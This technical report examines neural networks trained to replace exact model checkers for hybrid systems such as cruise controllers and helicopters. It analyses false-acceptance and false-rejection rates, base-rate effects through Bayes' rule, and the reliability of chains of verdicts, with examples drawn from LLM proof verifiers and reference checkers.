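# Learned classifiers as substitutes for exact verification, and when a one percent error rate is acceptable

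## Exact checkers and the learned classifiers that replace them

A learned checker is a classifier trained to predict the verdict of a slower, exact verification procedure and used in its place. It is fast, and in the better published cases it agrees with the exact procedure at least 99% of the time, but it can't guarantee that any single verdict is correct. Learned checkers combine machine learning with formal verification, which uses proof and exhaustive computation to establish that a system behaves as specified.

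Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018), in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, used a model of a car with six modes: one holds the set speed, one accelerates, and four apply two levels of brakes. The car is unsafe if its speed drops 1 m/s or more below the set speed. The controller must determine whether the car can become unsafe within the next ten seconds from its present state. One simulation isn't enough, because the model allows several futures from the same state. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021), in *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, checked this with dReal, a solver for nonlinear arithmetic, which took about 0.9 seconds per state. Their trained network took 2 milliseconds, including a test of whether to trust its prediction.

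The difference matters because the check is repeated at every control step. In the Simplex architecture, a common safety design, an unverified high-performance controller runs the system while a simpler, verified one stands by, and a decision module switches to the verified controller when danger is near. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that this protection lapses if the safety calculation takes longer than the control period.

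(Learning isn't the only way out. Jäger and colleagues do the exact analysis at design time and leave only a cheap lookup for the moving robot, at 0.028 milliseconds on average. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a Simplex design that computes the reachable states online, for short time horizons. A learned checker is most attractive where neither trick stretches far enough.)

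### Exactness, soundness and completeness

An exact checker reaches its verdict on a stated property by computation or proof, under stated assumptions. Examples are solvers, proof checkers, and model checkers, which explore all the behaviours of a formal model. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, note that model checking a system while it runs would be precise only up to the accuracy of the system's model. For example, a verdict based on a model of a car with new brakes may not hold for a car with worn ones.

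Even dReal gives a proof only when it finds that something is impossible. A finding that something is possible holds only up to a numerical tolerance that the user picks. Phan and colleagues therefore used dReal first to try to prove that no unsafe state is reachable and, if that failed, to try to refute the claim that the car stays safe. They planned to mark the state unsafe if both attempts failed, which never happened in their experiments.

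A checker is sound if every case it passes has the property being checked. It is complete if it passes every case that has the property. A type checker for a programming language is typically sound and incomplete. It lets no type error through, but it also rejects a harmless program whose only faulty line is in a branch that never runs. A tester that runs a program on ten inputs and passes it unless it crashes is complete, because a program that never crashes always passes. It is also unsound, because a program that passes may still crash on an eleventh input.

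Soundness depends on what a tool claims. Yannis Smaragdakis of the University of Athens defines it in his lecture slides as "analysis claim implies truth". A tool that claims to have found a race (two threads touching the same memory in an uncontrolled order) is sound if every race it reports is real. A type checker claims that errors are absent, so it is sound if it misses none. From here on, the claim is always "this case passes".

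Real exact checkers are often sound or complete, but not both. According to Cairoli and colleagues, no existing tool for hybrid systems (systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching) is both. Some tools search for a trajectory that breaks the requirement and return "unknown" if they find none. Others compute a region that contains every reachable state. If the region contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it contains some, the answer is again "unknown", because those unsafe states may not be reachable. Treating every "unknown" as a failure keeps the checker sound but makes it reject some safe systems.

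Outside hybrid systems, the standard is often lower. *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), a manifesto on program analysis, says that unsoundness is ubiquitous in practical whole-program analysers that aim for precision and scale, and that their builders treat soundness as an engineering choice. A learned checker is usually unsound too, but it should be compared with the tool it replaces, which may already let some bad cases through.

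### Why the exact answer can be slow, or out of reach

Some exact checks are slow because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For example, a logical formula over 60 yes-or-no variables has about 10^18 possible settings, and trying them all to see whether any makes the formula true would take some 36 years at a billion per second. Good solvers are much faster on many practical formulas, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time on every input. Timeouts are common in this field. In the experiments in *Neural Model Checking* (2024), the better of two academic model checkers ran out of time on 39% of the tasks, with a limit of five hours per task.

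Exact verification faces a harder barrier for hybrid systems. The standard formal model is the hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes, each with its own equations of motion, and conditions for jumping between modes. The reachability problem is to decide whether some run of the automaton gets from a given start to a given target. This problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every automaton. The proofs use an automaton that simulates a simple computer, storing the computer's counters in continuous variables, so that the automaton reaches the target exactly when the computer halts. An algorithm for reachability would then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can.

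A time limit, such as the cruise controller's ten seconds, makes reachability decidable only for some systems. Time is continuous, so there need be no limit on how many mode switches fit into one second. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2011) studied rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate of change lies within fixed bounds. It showed that, with a time limit, reachability becomes decidable if the variables never decrease but stays undecidable if they can both rise and fall. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) then showed that the decidable case is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

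A solver can still settle particular cases, and dReal labeled the cruise-control states at 0.9 seconds each. The theory rules out only a procedure that decides every case correctly. A classifier that always returns a verdict in two milliseconds is consistent with the theory because some of its verdicts are wrong.

### How the substitution works

The procedure is much the same for any exact checker. The exact checker or simulator that supplies the correct labels is called the oracle.

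1. Sample cases from some distribution. Phan and colleagues drew states uniformly, or in equal numbers of safe and unsafe, or according to how often the running system would visit them.
2. Label each case with the oracle. A simulator will do if the system has only one possible future from each state; otherwise this takes a full reachability checker. Bortolussi and colleagues used 20,000 cases to build each of most of their monitors and 10,000 to test it, which for cruise control comes to about seven and a half hours of dReal's time.
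3. Train the classifier, by adjusting its parameters to shrink the mismatch between its outputs and the oracle's labels. The output is usually a number between 0 and 1, and a cutoff turns it into a verdict. Perfect agreement on the training cases isn't the aim, because forcing it tends to make the classifier worse on new ones.
4. Test it on fresh cases that carry the same oracle's labels and played no part in training.
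5. Deploy the classifier alone.

The expensive computation still happens, but it happens beforehand. What the engineer gets in return is narrower than what went in. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017), in *How to Learn a Model Checker*, describe the trade as replacing a general-purpose model checker with a model-specific classifier. A model checker accepts any system and any property in its input language, while the classifier knows one system, one set of unsafe states and one time limit. Change the time limit and the labels are out of date. (Some variation is possible if the designer plans for it: the 2018 classifiers could take physical constants of the system as extra inputs.)

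The classifier also inherits the oracle's mistakes. In the 2017 work, the oracle was a simulator that advanced in fixed time steps, and it counted a state as unsafe only if the trajectory was unsafe at one of those steps. Neither the training labels nor the test labels would reflect a brief unsafe excursion between two steps, so missing it would not lower the measured accuracy. An accuracy figure measures agreement with the oracle, which indicates agreement with the truth only to the extent that the oracle is correct.

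### Verdicts and error rates

Call a case good if the exact checker would pass it and bad if it would fail it. There are then four possible outcomes.

| | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Learned checker passes it | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| Learned checker fails it | false rejection | correct rejection |

In the cruise-control setting, a false acceptance leaves the unverified controller in charge when it may lead to an unsafe state. A false rejection switches to the cautious controller unnecessarily, which reduces performance.

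Accuracy is the share of all cases on which the learned checker gives the correct verdict. The false-acceptance rate is the share of bad cases that it passes, and the false-rejection rate is the share of good cases that it fails. The base rate is the share of good cases among everything submitted to it. These four numbers hang together:

accuracy = base rate × (1 − false-rejection rate) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-acceptance rate)

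Two classifiers with the same accuracy can accept very different numbers of bad cases. Suppose a test set has 9,000 good cases and 1,000 bad ones, and a classifier with 99% accuracy makes 100 errors. If all 100 are false rejections, the false-rejection rate is 1.1% and the classifier accepts no bad cases. If all 100 are false acceptances, it accepts one bad case in ten.

Published error rates often have to be converted before they fit these definitions, partly because they use different denominators. Phan and colleagues divide each kind of error by the number of all test cases, while the definitions above divide by the number of bad cases or good cases alone. One of their networks, for a model of a spiking neuron, wrongly cleared 0.12% of all test cases. Half of those cases were bad by design, so the false-acceptance rate was 0.24%. If only 1% of the cases had been bad, the same 0.12% would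 have meant a false-acceptance rate of 12%.

The meaning of "positive" also varies between sources. Phan and colleagues call a state positive if the system can reach an unsafe state from it, so the dangerous error is a false negative. Cairoli and colleagues call a state positive if it satisfies the requirement, so the dangerous error is a false positive, although the two papers belong to the same line of research and share an author. Program analysts mostly use the word as Phan and colleagues do. For example, in a 2026 lecture on static analysis at the University of Washington, "positive" means an alarm. In this report, "false acceptance" always means passing a case that the exact checker would fail, whatever a given source calls it.

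### What a learned checker is not

Several other techniques combine verification with learning or with chance, and their error guarantees don't carry over to learned checkers.

Learning can also be used inside an exact method, as in *Neural Model Checking*, a later paper whose approach is quite different from the technique that the 2017 paper calls "neural model checking". In the later paper, a network learns a candidate ranking function, which assigns values to the system's states. A valid ranking function proves the desired property, and an exact solver checks whether the candidate is valid. A badly trained network produces a candidate that fails this check, which wastes time and leaves the property unproved but cannot cause a false acceptance. The same is true of any learned heuristic that only guides where an exact solver looks first. *Neural Model Checking* reports that its method timed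 out on 7% of the tasks, compared with 39% for the academic tools.

Statistical model checking runs a system that behaves randomly many times to estimate the probability that it meets a requirement. The systems in Phan and colleagues' study are not probabilistic, so from each state an unsafe state either is reachable or isn't. They borrow a statistical test from statistical model checking, but they apply it to the classifier rather than to the system, to establish how often the classifier's predictions are correct over a distribution of states.

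A learned checker's 1% error rate differs from the proven error bound of a randomized algorithm. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard method for deciding whether a large number is prime, passes every prime, and in each round it passes an odd composite number with probability at most one quarter. That bound holds for every such composite, even one picked by an adversary, because the probability comes from the algorithm's own random choices. The learned checker's error rate depends instead on which cases come up. Repeating the Miller–Rabin test with new random choices makes an error less likely, but an ordinary trained network gives the same verdict on a given state every time, so rerunning it doesn't reduce its error.

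## A neural network in place of a model checker

Phan and colleagues' method, neural state classification, trains a small neural network to use in place of a hybrid-system model checker. Their 2018 study tested it on six models, from a neuron with two variables to a helicopter with 29. The study is worth reading closely because it reports both kinds of error, tests the networks on more than one selection of states, and tries two ways of removing the dangerous errors.

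### The question the network has to answer

A bouncing ball is one of the simplest hybrid automata. *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) models it with two continuous variables, height and velocity, and two modes, falling and bouncing back. The modes need separate equations because air drag works against gravity on the way down and with it on the way up. When the height reaches zero, the automaton jumps from falling to bouncing back and multiplies the velocity by a constant. When the velocity reaches zero, it jumps back to falling.

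The condition for a jump is its guard, and the change the jump makes to the variables is its reset. Each mode also has an invariant, a condition that must hold while the automaton stays in that mode. When the guard is true, the automaton can jump, but it doesn't have to until the invariant fails, so a single state can have several possible futures.

The cruise controller from the previous section is a larger automaton of the same sort. Its variables are the gap between the car's speed and the set speed, a running total of that gap, and a clock. Eleven transitions connect its six modes. In the lighter braking modes, the deceleration rises from 1.2 to 2.5 m/s² and then stays at that level.

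The network has to solve the time-bounded reachability problem from the previous section for one state at a time. A state s is bad if some trajectory starting in s enters the set U of unsafe states between time 0 and the time limit T, even if s itself is not in U. The exact classifier F\* maps every bad state to 1 and every other state to 0, and the network has to approximate it.

Ordinary model checking only has to determine whether any permitted starting state is bad. An engineer needs F\* for all states if a disturbance can push the system outside the permitted starting states, or if a monitor has to start from whatever state the system is in. Phan and colleagues left the states in U out of their data. Those states are bad whatever the time limit, so including them would mostly have inflated the measured accuracy.

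(The 2018 work handles only this one type of question. Cairoli and colleagues describe later versions for requirements in a temporal logic, including some where the network predicts a margin instead of a yes or no. The margin is how far a trajectory could shift before the verdict changed.)

### Labels from a solver and a simulator

For systems with several futures per state, the labels came from dReal, which receives a logical formula expressing that some trajectory from s reaches U. The numerical tolerance from the previous section is a small amount δ by which dReal can loosen every comparison in the formula, so that "the height is zero" in the bouncing ball's guard becomes "the height is within δ of zero". dReal then answers either that the original formula is false or that the loosened formula is true. When both are correct, it may return either answer.

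That slack makes the problem solvable. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) replaces ordinary completeness, which no exact solver can achieve for such formulas, with this looser requirement. Gao and colleagues add that a system that becomes unsafe under a disturbance of size δ should count as unsafe anyway, because physical systems always face slight disturbances.

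A proof of safety from dReal also covers only trajectories that stay within a maximum number of jumps, which the user must set. This limit seems harmless for the cruise controller, because its guards are designed to prevent rapid switching back and forth, but for another automaton a low maximum could give a bad state the label "good".

For the other systems, Phan and colleagues used a simulator built on a standard MATLAB routine that adjusts its own step size and detects when the trajectory enters U. It improves on their 2017 simulator, which checked only at fixed time steps. The results are still numerical approximations, not proofs, but each label takes little computation, which is important below.

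### Three ways of choosing the states

Uniform sampling gives every state in a rectangular region the same chance of being chosen. It is simple, but the share of bad states in the sample roughly matches their share in the region. In the 2017 paper, Phan and colleagues give that share for three of the systems: 12.5% for the pendulum, 54.7% for the neuron and 72.2% for the quadcopter. If U is a small part of the state space, a uniform sample may contain too few bad states for the network to learn from.

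Balanced sampling fixes this by drawing equal numbers of good and bad states. The good ones come from uniform sampling plus the oracle. For the bad ones, Phan and colleagues run the system backwards. They build a reverse automaton with the same modes, with all the equations of motion negated and all the jumps turned round, and start it from a random unsafe state. Whenever several jumps are available, the simulation picks one at random. Any state it passes through within the time limit must be bad, because the original automaton can travel the same path forwards into U. The method therefore produces as many bad states as anyone wants without a single call to dReal. (It does need resets that can be undone. A reset that works like a one-way function would defeat it.)

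The bad states produced this way lie where backward paths from U tend to go, so they aren't a uniform sample of all bad states. A balanced test set therefore has a different distribution of bad states from a uniform test set, as well as a different proportion of them.

The remaining method, dynamics-aware sampling, imitates a system in use. It starts from random permitted initial states, explores trajectories at random for longer than T, and records how often each state occurs. Test states then appear about as often as they would during monitoring. Phan and colleagues consider this method the most appropriate for online monitoring, but they advise against training on its samples alone because they are usually so lopsided.

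### A very small network

The network takes the state variables as inputs and has three hidden layers of ten neurons each. For a system with two variables, it has 261 adjustable parameters. A state fails if the network's output is at least 0.5. Phan and colleagues trained the network on 20,000 labelled states by reducing the mean squared error, and tested it on another 10,000. Training took between 2 and 19 seconds, and the trained network classifies a state in about a millisecond.

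In principle, a neural network with one hidden layer can imitate a model checker. Given enough neurons, such a network can approximate practically any function as closely as desired, and Phan and colleagues prove that F\* qualifies under mild assumptions. This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or how many labelled states it would need. Phan and colleagues chose the network size by trial. One layer of five neurons was too small for the neuron and pendulum models, while on the quadcopter and cruise controller, larger networks tended to fit the training states too closely and did worse on new ones.

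### Results on six systems

These are the results for uniform sampling. Both kinds of error are shares of all 10,000 tested states.

| System | Size of model | Unsafe if | Accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | 2 variables | it leans more than 45° | 99.98% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Cruise controller | 3 variables, 6 modes | speed is 1 m/s or more too low | 99.95% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
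| Quadcopter | 7 variables, 2 modes | it hits the ground | 99.83% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Spiking neuron | 2 variables, 1 mode | its voltage drops too low | 99.81% | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| Helicopter | 29 variables | it hits the ground | 98.49% | 0.84% | 0.67% |
| Powertrain | 5 differential equations, 2 modes | the air–fuel ratio is over 50% off target | 96.68% | 1.28% | 2.04% |

Balanced sampling gave similar results, with accuracies from 97.2% for the powertrain to 99.94% for the cruise controller. Phan and colleagues also certified the accuracy for four of the systems with a sequential statistical test. They consider false acceptances at this level tolerable in many practical applications.

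The 99.9% accuracy can be judged against another classifier in the paper, which does no real learning and just copies the label of the nearest training state. This classifier was 99.49% accurate on the cruise controller, 99.53% on the quadcopter and 99.69% on the pendulum. So for three of the six systems, getting past 99% takes little further work once 20,000 labelled states are available, presumably because most states are far from any change of verdict. On the cruise controller, the network cut the errors from 51 to 5 in 10,000. Copying the nearest label was only 71% accurate on the powertrain and 67% on the helicopter, and the network did far better on both.

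Results also vary with the training run. In a follow-up that adds a way to withhold doubtful verdicts, Bortolussi and colleagues trained networks of the same size again with different software and somewhat fewer training states. Over six systems, four shared with the 2018 study, the average accuracy was 99.68%, which supports the general finding. But the pendulum network made 45 errors in 10,000 on average, compared with 2 for the 2018 network. A published accuracy applies only to the network that was tested, so an engineer who trains a new one the same way has to measure its accuracy again.

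### Which states the error rate is a share of

Phan and colleagues give false acceptances as a share of all tested states, so converting their figures into false-acceptance rates requires knowing how many of the states were bad. Their best powertrain network, which had more training data than the one in the table, was more than 99% accurate and falsely accepted 0.33% of all tested states. If 5% of the states were bad, then out of 100,000 states, 5,000 would be bad and the network would accept 330 of them. Its false-acceptance rate would be 6.6%, or about one bad state in fifteen.

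The 5% is hypothetical, and the true figure for the powertrain must be better. The appendix to the 2018 study doesn't give the shares of good and bad states, but its other figures put limits on them. The nearest-label method falsely accepted 14.5% of all the powertrain states, so at least about 14.5% of them were bad. It also falsely rejected about 14%, so at least that many were good. The network that falsely accepted 0.33% of all states therefore accepted between 0.4% and 2.3% of the bad ones. By the same reasoning, the best helicopter network, which falsely accepted 0.04% of all states, accepted at most about 0.24% of the bad ones.

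For the systems whose shares of bad states appear in the 2017 paper, the error rates can be converted directly. The neuron network accepted about 0.2% of the bad states, the quadcopter network about 0.1%, and the pendulum network none. These are good results. Dividing by the number of bad states instead of all tested states changes the rates little because bad states were so common in the tests.

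(There is a small puzzle here. For the neuron and the quadcopter, the 2017 and 2018 papers list identical accuracies for the same five types of classifier, but with the two kinds of error exchanged, so one of the papers probably has its columns the wrong way round. For the networks it makes almost no difference. For a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, it decides whether 0.69% or 1.98% of all quadcopter states were false acceptances.)

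### What more data did

Phan and colleagues increased the training set for the powertrain and the helicopter from 20,000 states to a million. Accuracy on the helicopter rose from 98.49% to 99.92%, and false acceptances fell from 0.84% to 0.04% of all states. On the powertrain, accuracy rose from 96.68% to 99.25%, and false acceptances fell from 1.28% to 0.33%. Using fifty times as much data removed about 95% of the errors on the helicopter but only 77% of those on the powertrain.

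They attribute the helicopter's difficulty to its 29 variables and the powertrain's to its highly nonlinear dynamics. The results fit that explanation. In 29 dimensions, 20,000 points are spread very thinly, so adding more is an obvious remedy. If the boundary between good and bad states is intricate, as it may be for the powertrain, each additional point helps less.

A million labels are affordable from a simulator. From dReal, at the cruise controller's 0.9 seconds per state, they would take more than ten days of computing. Bortolussi and colleagues needed about 2.4 seconds per state for a model of three connected water tanks, which would make it four weeks. The systems with several futures per state are the ones for which a fast substitute is most attractive, and they are also the ones for which this remedy costs most. (Both of these happened to be easy to learn, so the question didn't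 arise.)

### What extra parameters and longer time limits did

Phan and colleagues used the neuron model to test physical constants as extra inputs. Each constant ranged from 50% below to 50% above its usual value, and the training set had 110,000 states. Accuracy was 99.8% with one extra input and 99.7% with two. It dropped to 97.9% with three, and false acceptances rose from 0.2% to 1.6% of all states. Accuracy was 98.1% with four and 97.8% with five.

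The paper's explanation for the drop in accuracy is that the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, while the training set stayed the same size. This can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy fell sharply at the third parameter and then hardly changed. The third parameter is the voltage to which the neuron resets after firing, normally −65. A voltage of −68.5 or lower counts as unsafe, and the chosen range for the reset voltage runs down to −97.5, so for close to half of that range the neuron enters the unsafe region as soon as it fires. This adds a new way for a state to be bad, which may have made the problem harder independently of the number of inputs.

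The time limit also affects accuracy, at least for some systems. In the 2017 paper, Phan and colleagues varied the limit and found that accuracy barely changed on the pendulum and the neuron. On the quadcopter, accuracy held steady up to a limit of 16, then fell by about two percentage points by 20. The 2018 result for the quadcopter, 99.83%, is for a limit of 15. An engineer who wanted slightly more warning would have needed a limit in the range where accuracy fell.

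### Testing on the states a running system visits

For this test, Phan and colleagues trained each network on 10,000 uniform or balanced states plus 10,000 dynamics-aware ones, and tested it on dynamics-aware states only. Most accuracies changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. The main exception was the powertrain, where accuracy rose from 96.68% to 100% with only 20,000 training states.

They suggest that the running powertrain mostly visits states that are easy to classify, which is plausible. A working controller keeps the air–fuel ratio close to its target, whereas much of a uniform sample consists of combinations of values that the engine would hardly ever reach. This would explain why the powertrain was the hardest of the six problems when states were sampled uniformly but the easiest when they were taken from runs of the system.

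The 100% score doesn't prove that the network had learned the hard part. Dynamics-aware samples are typically very unbalanced, and the study doesn't report how many bad states this one contained. If there were very few, a classifier that passed every state would also have scored close to 100%.

By contrast, accuracy on the cruise controller fell from 99.95% to 99.14%, or from 5 errors in 10,000 to 86. Some of the drop may come from the different training set, only half of which was uniform. But nobody would have predicted the drop from the uniform result, and the cruise controller is the sort of system for which a runtime monitor makes sense.

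### Moving the threshold

The easiest way to reduce false acceptances is to lower the output threshold at which a state fails. For the powertrain network trained on a million states, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.34 reduced false acceptances from 0.33% to 0.21% of all states and accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. For the neuron, a threshold of 0.32 reduced false acceptances from 0.10% to 0.05% with almost no loss of accuracy. A threshold of 0.06 eliminated them but reduced accuracy by 0.37 percentage points.

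False rejections can rise by more than accuracy falls, because a drop in false acceptances offsets part of the rise. In the last example, false rejections must have risen by 0.47 percentage points, to roughly six times their previous rate. Phan and colleagues also appear to have chosen these thresholds using the results for the test states. A threshold that leaves no false acceptances among 10,000 known states may well leave a few among 10,000 new ones.

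### Retraining on errors found by search

The other method, falsification-guided adaptation, goes looking for false acceptances and trains on them. Each round works as follows.

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the most promising candidates, searches for states where the network's output is as far as possible from the oracle's label.
2. The falsely accepted states among them join the training set. False rejections are thrown away.
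3. The network trains further on the enlarged set, and the next round begins. The process stops when the search finds no more false acceptances.

This expands the region the network rejects to include the bad states it used to pass, along with some good states.

This worked well on the neuron, the quadcopter and the helicopter. The search first found hundreds or thousands of false acceptances per round, but after five to ten rounds it found none. The share of false acceptances among the test states also fell to zero, while false rejections rose only slightly. The 2017 paper used an earlier version that collected errors from random test sets instead of a search. On 10,000 fresh states, it reduced one network's false acceptances from 13 to 0 but increased its false rejections from 9 to 71.

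For the powertrain, the search kept finding about 70 false acceptances in every round, even after 150 rounds. By then false acceptances had fallen from 0.33% to 0.15% of all states, while false rejections had risen from 0.48% to 2.89%. Per 10,000 states, that is 18 fewer false acceptances and 241 more false rejections, or about 13 added for each one removed. Moving the threshold to 0.34 had removed 12 false acceptances and added about 22 false rejections, fewer than two for each one removed. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the last errors are presumably harder to remove than the first by any method. Still, for this system it would make sense to try moving the threshold first.

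The retrained powertrain network also has an accuracy of only about 97%. This is easy to miss in the study's abstract, which gives the accuracy range before tuning (99.25% to 99.98%) and the lower range of false acceptances after tuning (0.15% to 0), although no single powertrain network achieved both.

### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

Phan and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the retraining loop eventually eliminates all false acceptances with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The first assumption is that, in every round, the network rejects all the bad states in its training set and makes false rejections no more often on that set than on new states. The second is that the search always finds a false acceptance if there is one. They acknowledge that both may be difficult to guarantee in practice.

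The assumption about the network gets harder to satisfy every round, because the list of awkward bad states grows while the network stays the same size. Training reduces the average error over all the states but doesn't guarantee that the network classifies every bad state correctly. A network could easily satisfy the assumption by rejecting nearly everything, and the theorem allows this because it puts no limit on false rejections. The powertrain network seems to have moved somewhat in that direction. The proof also relies on a standard bound on how much worse a classifier can do on new cases than on its training cases. That bound assumes that both come from the same distribution, which is no longer true once a search picks the training cases.

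The assumption about the search is even more demanding. Because the state variables are real numbers, the set of falsely accepted states is either empty or infinite, but an infinite set can still be so thin that a genetic algorithm never samples a state from it. If the search always found a falsely accepted state when one existed, finding none would prove that the network accepts no bad state anywhere in the state space. Proving that is itself an exact verification problem, and a harder one than checking a single state, which was already too slow to do while the car was moving.

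## From 99% accuracy to the chance that a given verdict is wrong

People measure a learned checker's error rates on cases whose status they already know. A user knows only the verdict, and so needs the share of accepted cases that are good. That share depends on the checker's error rates on good and bad cases. It also depends on the base rate, the proportion of all checked cases that are good, which isn't a property of the checker.

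### Bayes' rule for an accepted case

Take a checker with both error rates at 1%, and give it 100,000 cases of which 1% are good. It passes 990 of the 1,000 good cases. It also passes 1% of the 99,000 bad ones, which is another 990. Half of what it accepts is therefore bad, although its verdict is correct on 99% of the cases. Bayes' rule puts the same calculation in general form:

chance that an accepted case is good = base rate × (1 − false-rejection rate) ÷ [base rate × (1 − false-rejection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-acceptance rate]

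The top line counts the good cases that the checker accepts, and the bracket counts everything it accepts. For the same checker and 100,000 cases, four base rates give these results:

| Base rate | Good cases accepted | Bad cases accepted | Chance that an accepted case is good | Chance that a rejected case is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 92% | 99.9% |
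| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% | 99.999% |

The accuracy is 99% in every row.

The rule is easier to use with odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a case is good by (1 − false-rejection rate) ÷ false-acceptance rate, which is 99 for this checker. At a base rate of 1%, the odds go from 1:99 to 1:1. At 0.1%, they go from 1:999 to only about 1:10. Removing every false rejection would only raise the factor to 100, while halving the false-acceptance rate would double it. At a base rate of 0.1%, the false-acceptance rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for an accepted case to be 99% likely to be good.

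Low base rates come up when a generator proposes many candidates and few of them are any good. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind mathematics agent on 700 problems of Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The agent includes an AI verifier that works on proofs in ordinary prose, and 212 responses came back as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could grade 200 of them, and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. The low base rate isn't the whole explanation, though. Counting one candidate per problem, at most 637 were bad and the verifier passed at least 137 of those, a false-acceptance rate of 21% or more. A rate of 1% would have let through about six bad proofs alongside the 63 correct ones. (The agent may have discarded several attempts per problem, in which case the rate per attempt was lower.)

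When a language model writes the candidates, the base rate is the model's accuracy, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses Bayes' rule in this form. If the checker's error rates stayed fixed, as the table assumes, the same checker would be more trustworthy behind a stronger model. In practice, the error rates can change along with the base rate. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) checked short programs with a fixed set of unit tests, using a larger set of tests as the oracle. The fixed tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's wrong programs are closer to being right. An engineer who changes the generator therefore has to measure both the error rates and the base rate again.

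### A checker that always answers "safe"

A runtime monitor usually has the reverse base rate, because a working system spends most of its time in good states. If 99% of the states are good and both error rates are 1%, an accepted state is good with probability 99.99%, but a rejected state is bad only half the time. The less reliable verdict is always the one that predicts the rarer kind of state.

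Most of the 99.99% comes from the base rate. When 1% of the states are unsafe, a checker that ignores its input and always answers "safe" is 99% accurate, the same as the checker with 1% error rates, and 99% of the states it accepts are safe. But out of 100,000 states, it accepts all 1,000 unsafe ones, while the checker with 1% error rates accepts 10.

Two measures distinguish these checkers. The first is how much an acceptance raises the probability of correctness above the base rate. The real checker raises it from 99% to 99.99%, while the constant one does not change it. The second is the Youden index J, which is one minus the false-acceptance rate minus the false-rejection rate. J is 0.98 for the real checker and 0 for the constant one, regardless of the base rate.

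### Axelsson's argument about alarms

Axelsson illustrated this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000, after a conference version in 1999) with the example of a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day. If there are two attempted intrusions a day and each affects about ten records, about 20 of the million records are bad. An alarm is a failing verdict, so Axelsson's "false alarm" is a false rejection.

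For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every intrusion can raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it raises one on 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real. At the 1% rate in the table above, only 0.2% are real, and there are some 10,000 false alarms a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, increasing the detection rate from 70% to 100% only raises the share of real alarms from 58% to 66%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits what such a system can do. The paper introduces this arithmetic, which wasn't new, with a textbook example of a 99% accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

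The argument also depends on how people respond to alarms. Axelsson cites research on operators in places like power stations and paper mills, suggesting that most would completely stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. No one had yet done such experiments in computer security.

Recent measurements on language models also show that flags are less reliable when errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented or corrupted references in scientific papers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 47.6% of the bad references and 5.0% of the genuine ones. On the benchmark, where 54% of the references are bad, about 92% of its flags are right. If only 2% were bad, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, about 16% of its flags would be right, the highest figure among the independent tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught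 91% of the bad references, but at the 2% rate fewer than one in 35 of its flags would be right. A pass from Gemini 2.5 Pro at that rate raises the chance that a reference is genuine only slightly, from 98% to about 98.9%.

### Many verdicts in a row

Many uses need a long run of correct verdicts. A monitor that runs ten times a second gives 100 verdicts in ten seconds, and a proof checker may have to check 100 steps. If each verdict is right with probability 99% and the errors are independent, all 100 are right with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. The probability is 90% for ten verdicts and 0.004% for 1,000. For all 100 verdicts to be right with probability 99%, the error rate per verdict has to be about 0.01%.

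Accepting a proof only if every step passes makes the check stricter but gives no stronger evidence against a single bad step. With both error rates at 1%, a flawless 100-step proof passes only 37% of the time, and a proof with one bad step passes 0.37% of the time. The ratio is 99, the same as when checking a single step.

Correlation leaves the average number of errors at one per 100 verdicts, but it changes how they bunch. At one extreme, 99 chains in 100 are entirely right and the hundredth is entirely wrong. At the other, the errors are spread so evenly that every chain contains exactly one, and no chain is entirely right. So an accuracy of 99% per verdict, with nothing known about dependence, guarantees nothing about a chain of 100. (An error rate of 0.01% does guarantee 99% for the chain, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual chances.)

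Real errors tend to cluster. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a measurement in which language models attempted each question eight times and an automatic checker graded the attempts. The checker's failures on the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although the difficulty of the question may explain part of that. Suppose verdicts in chains of 100 had a 1% error rate and this same correlation, and the error rate varied between chains according to a beta distribution, a standard model for such data. Then about 95% of the chains would be entirely right, compared with 37% if errors were independent. The other 5% would average about 21 wrong verdicts each.

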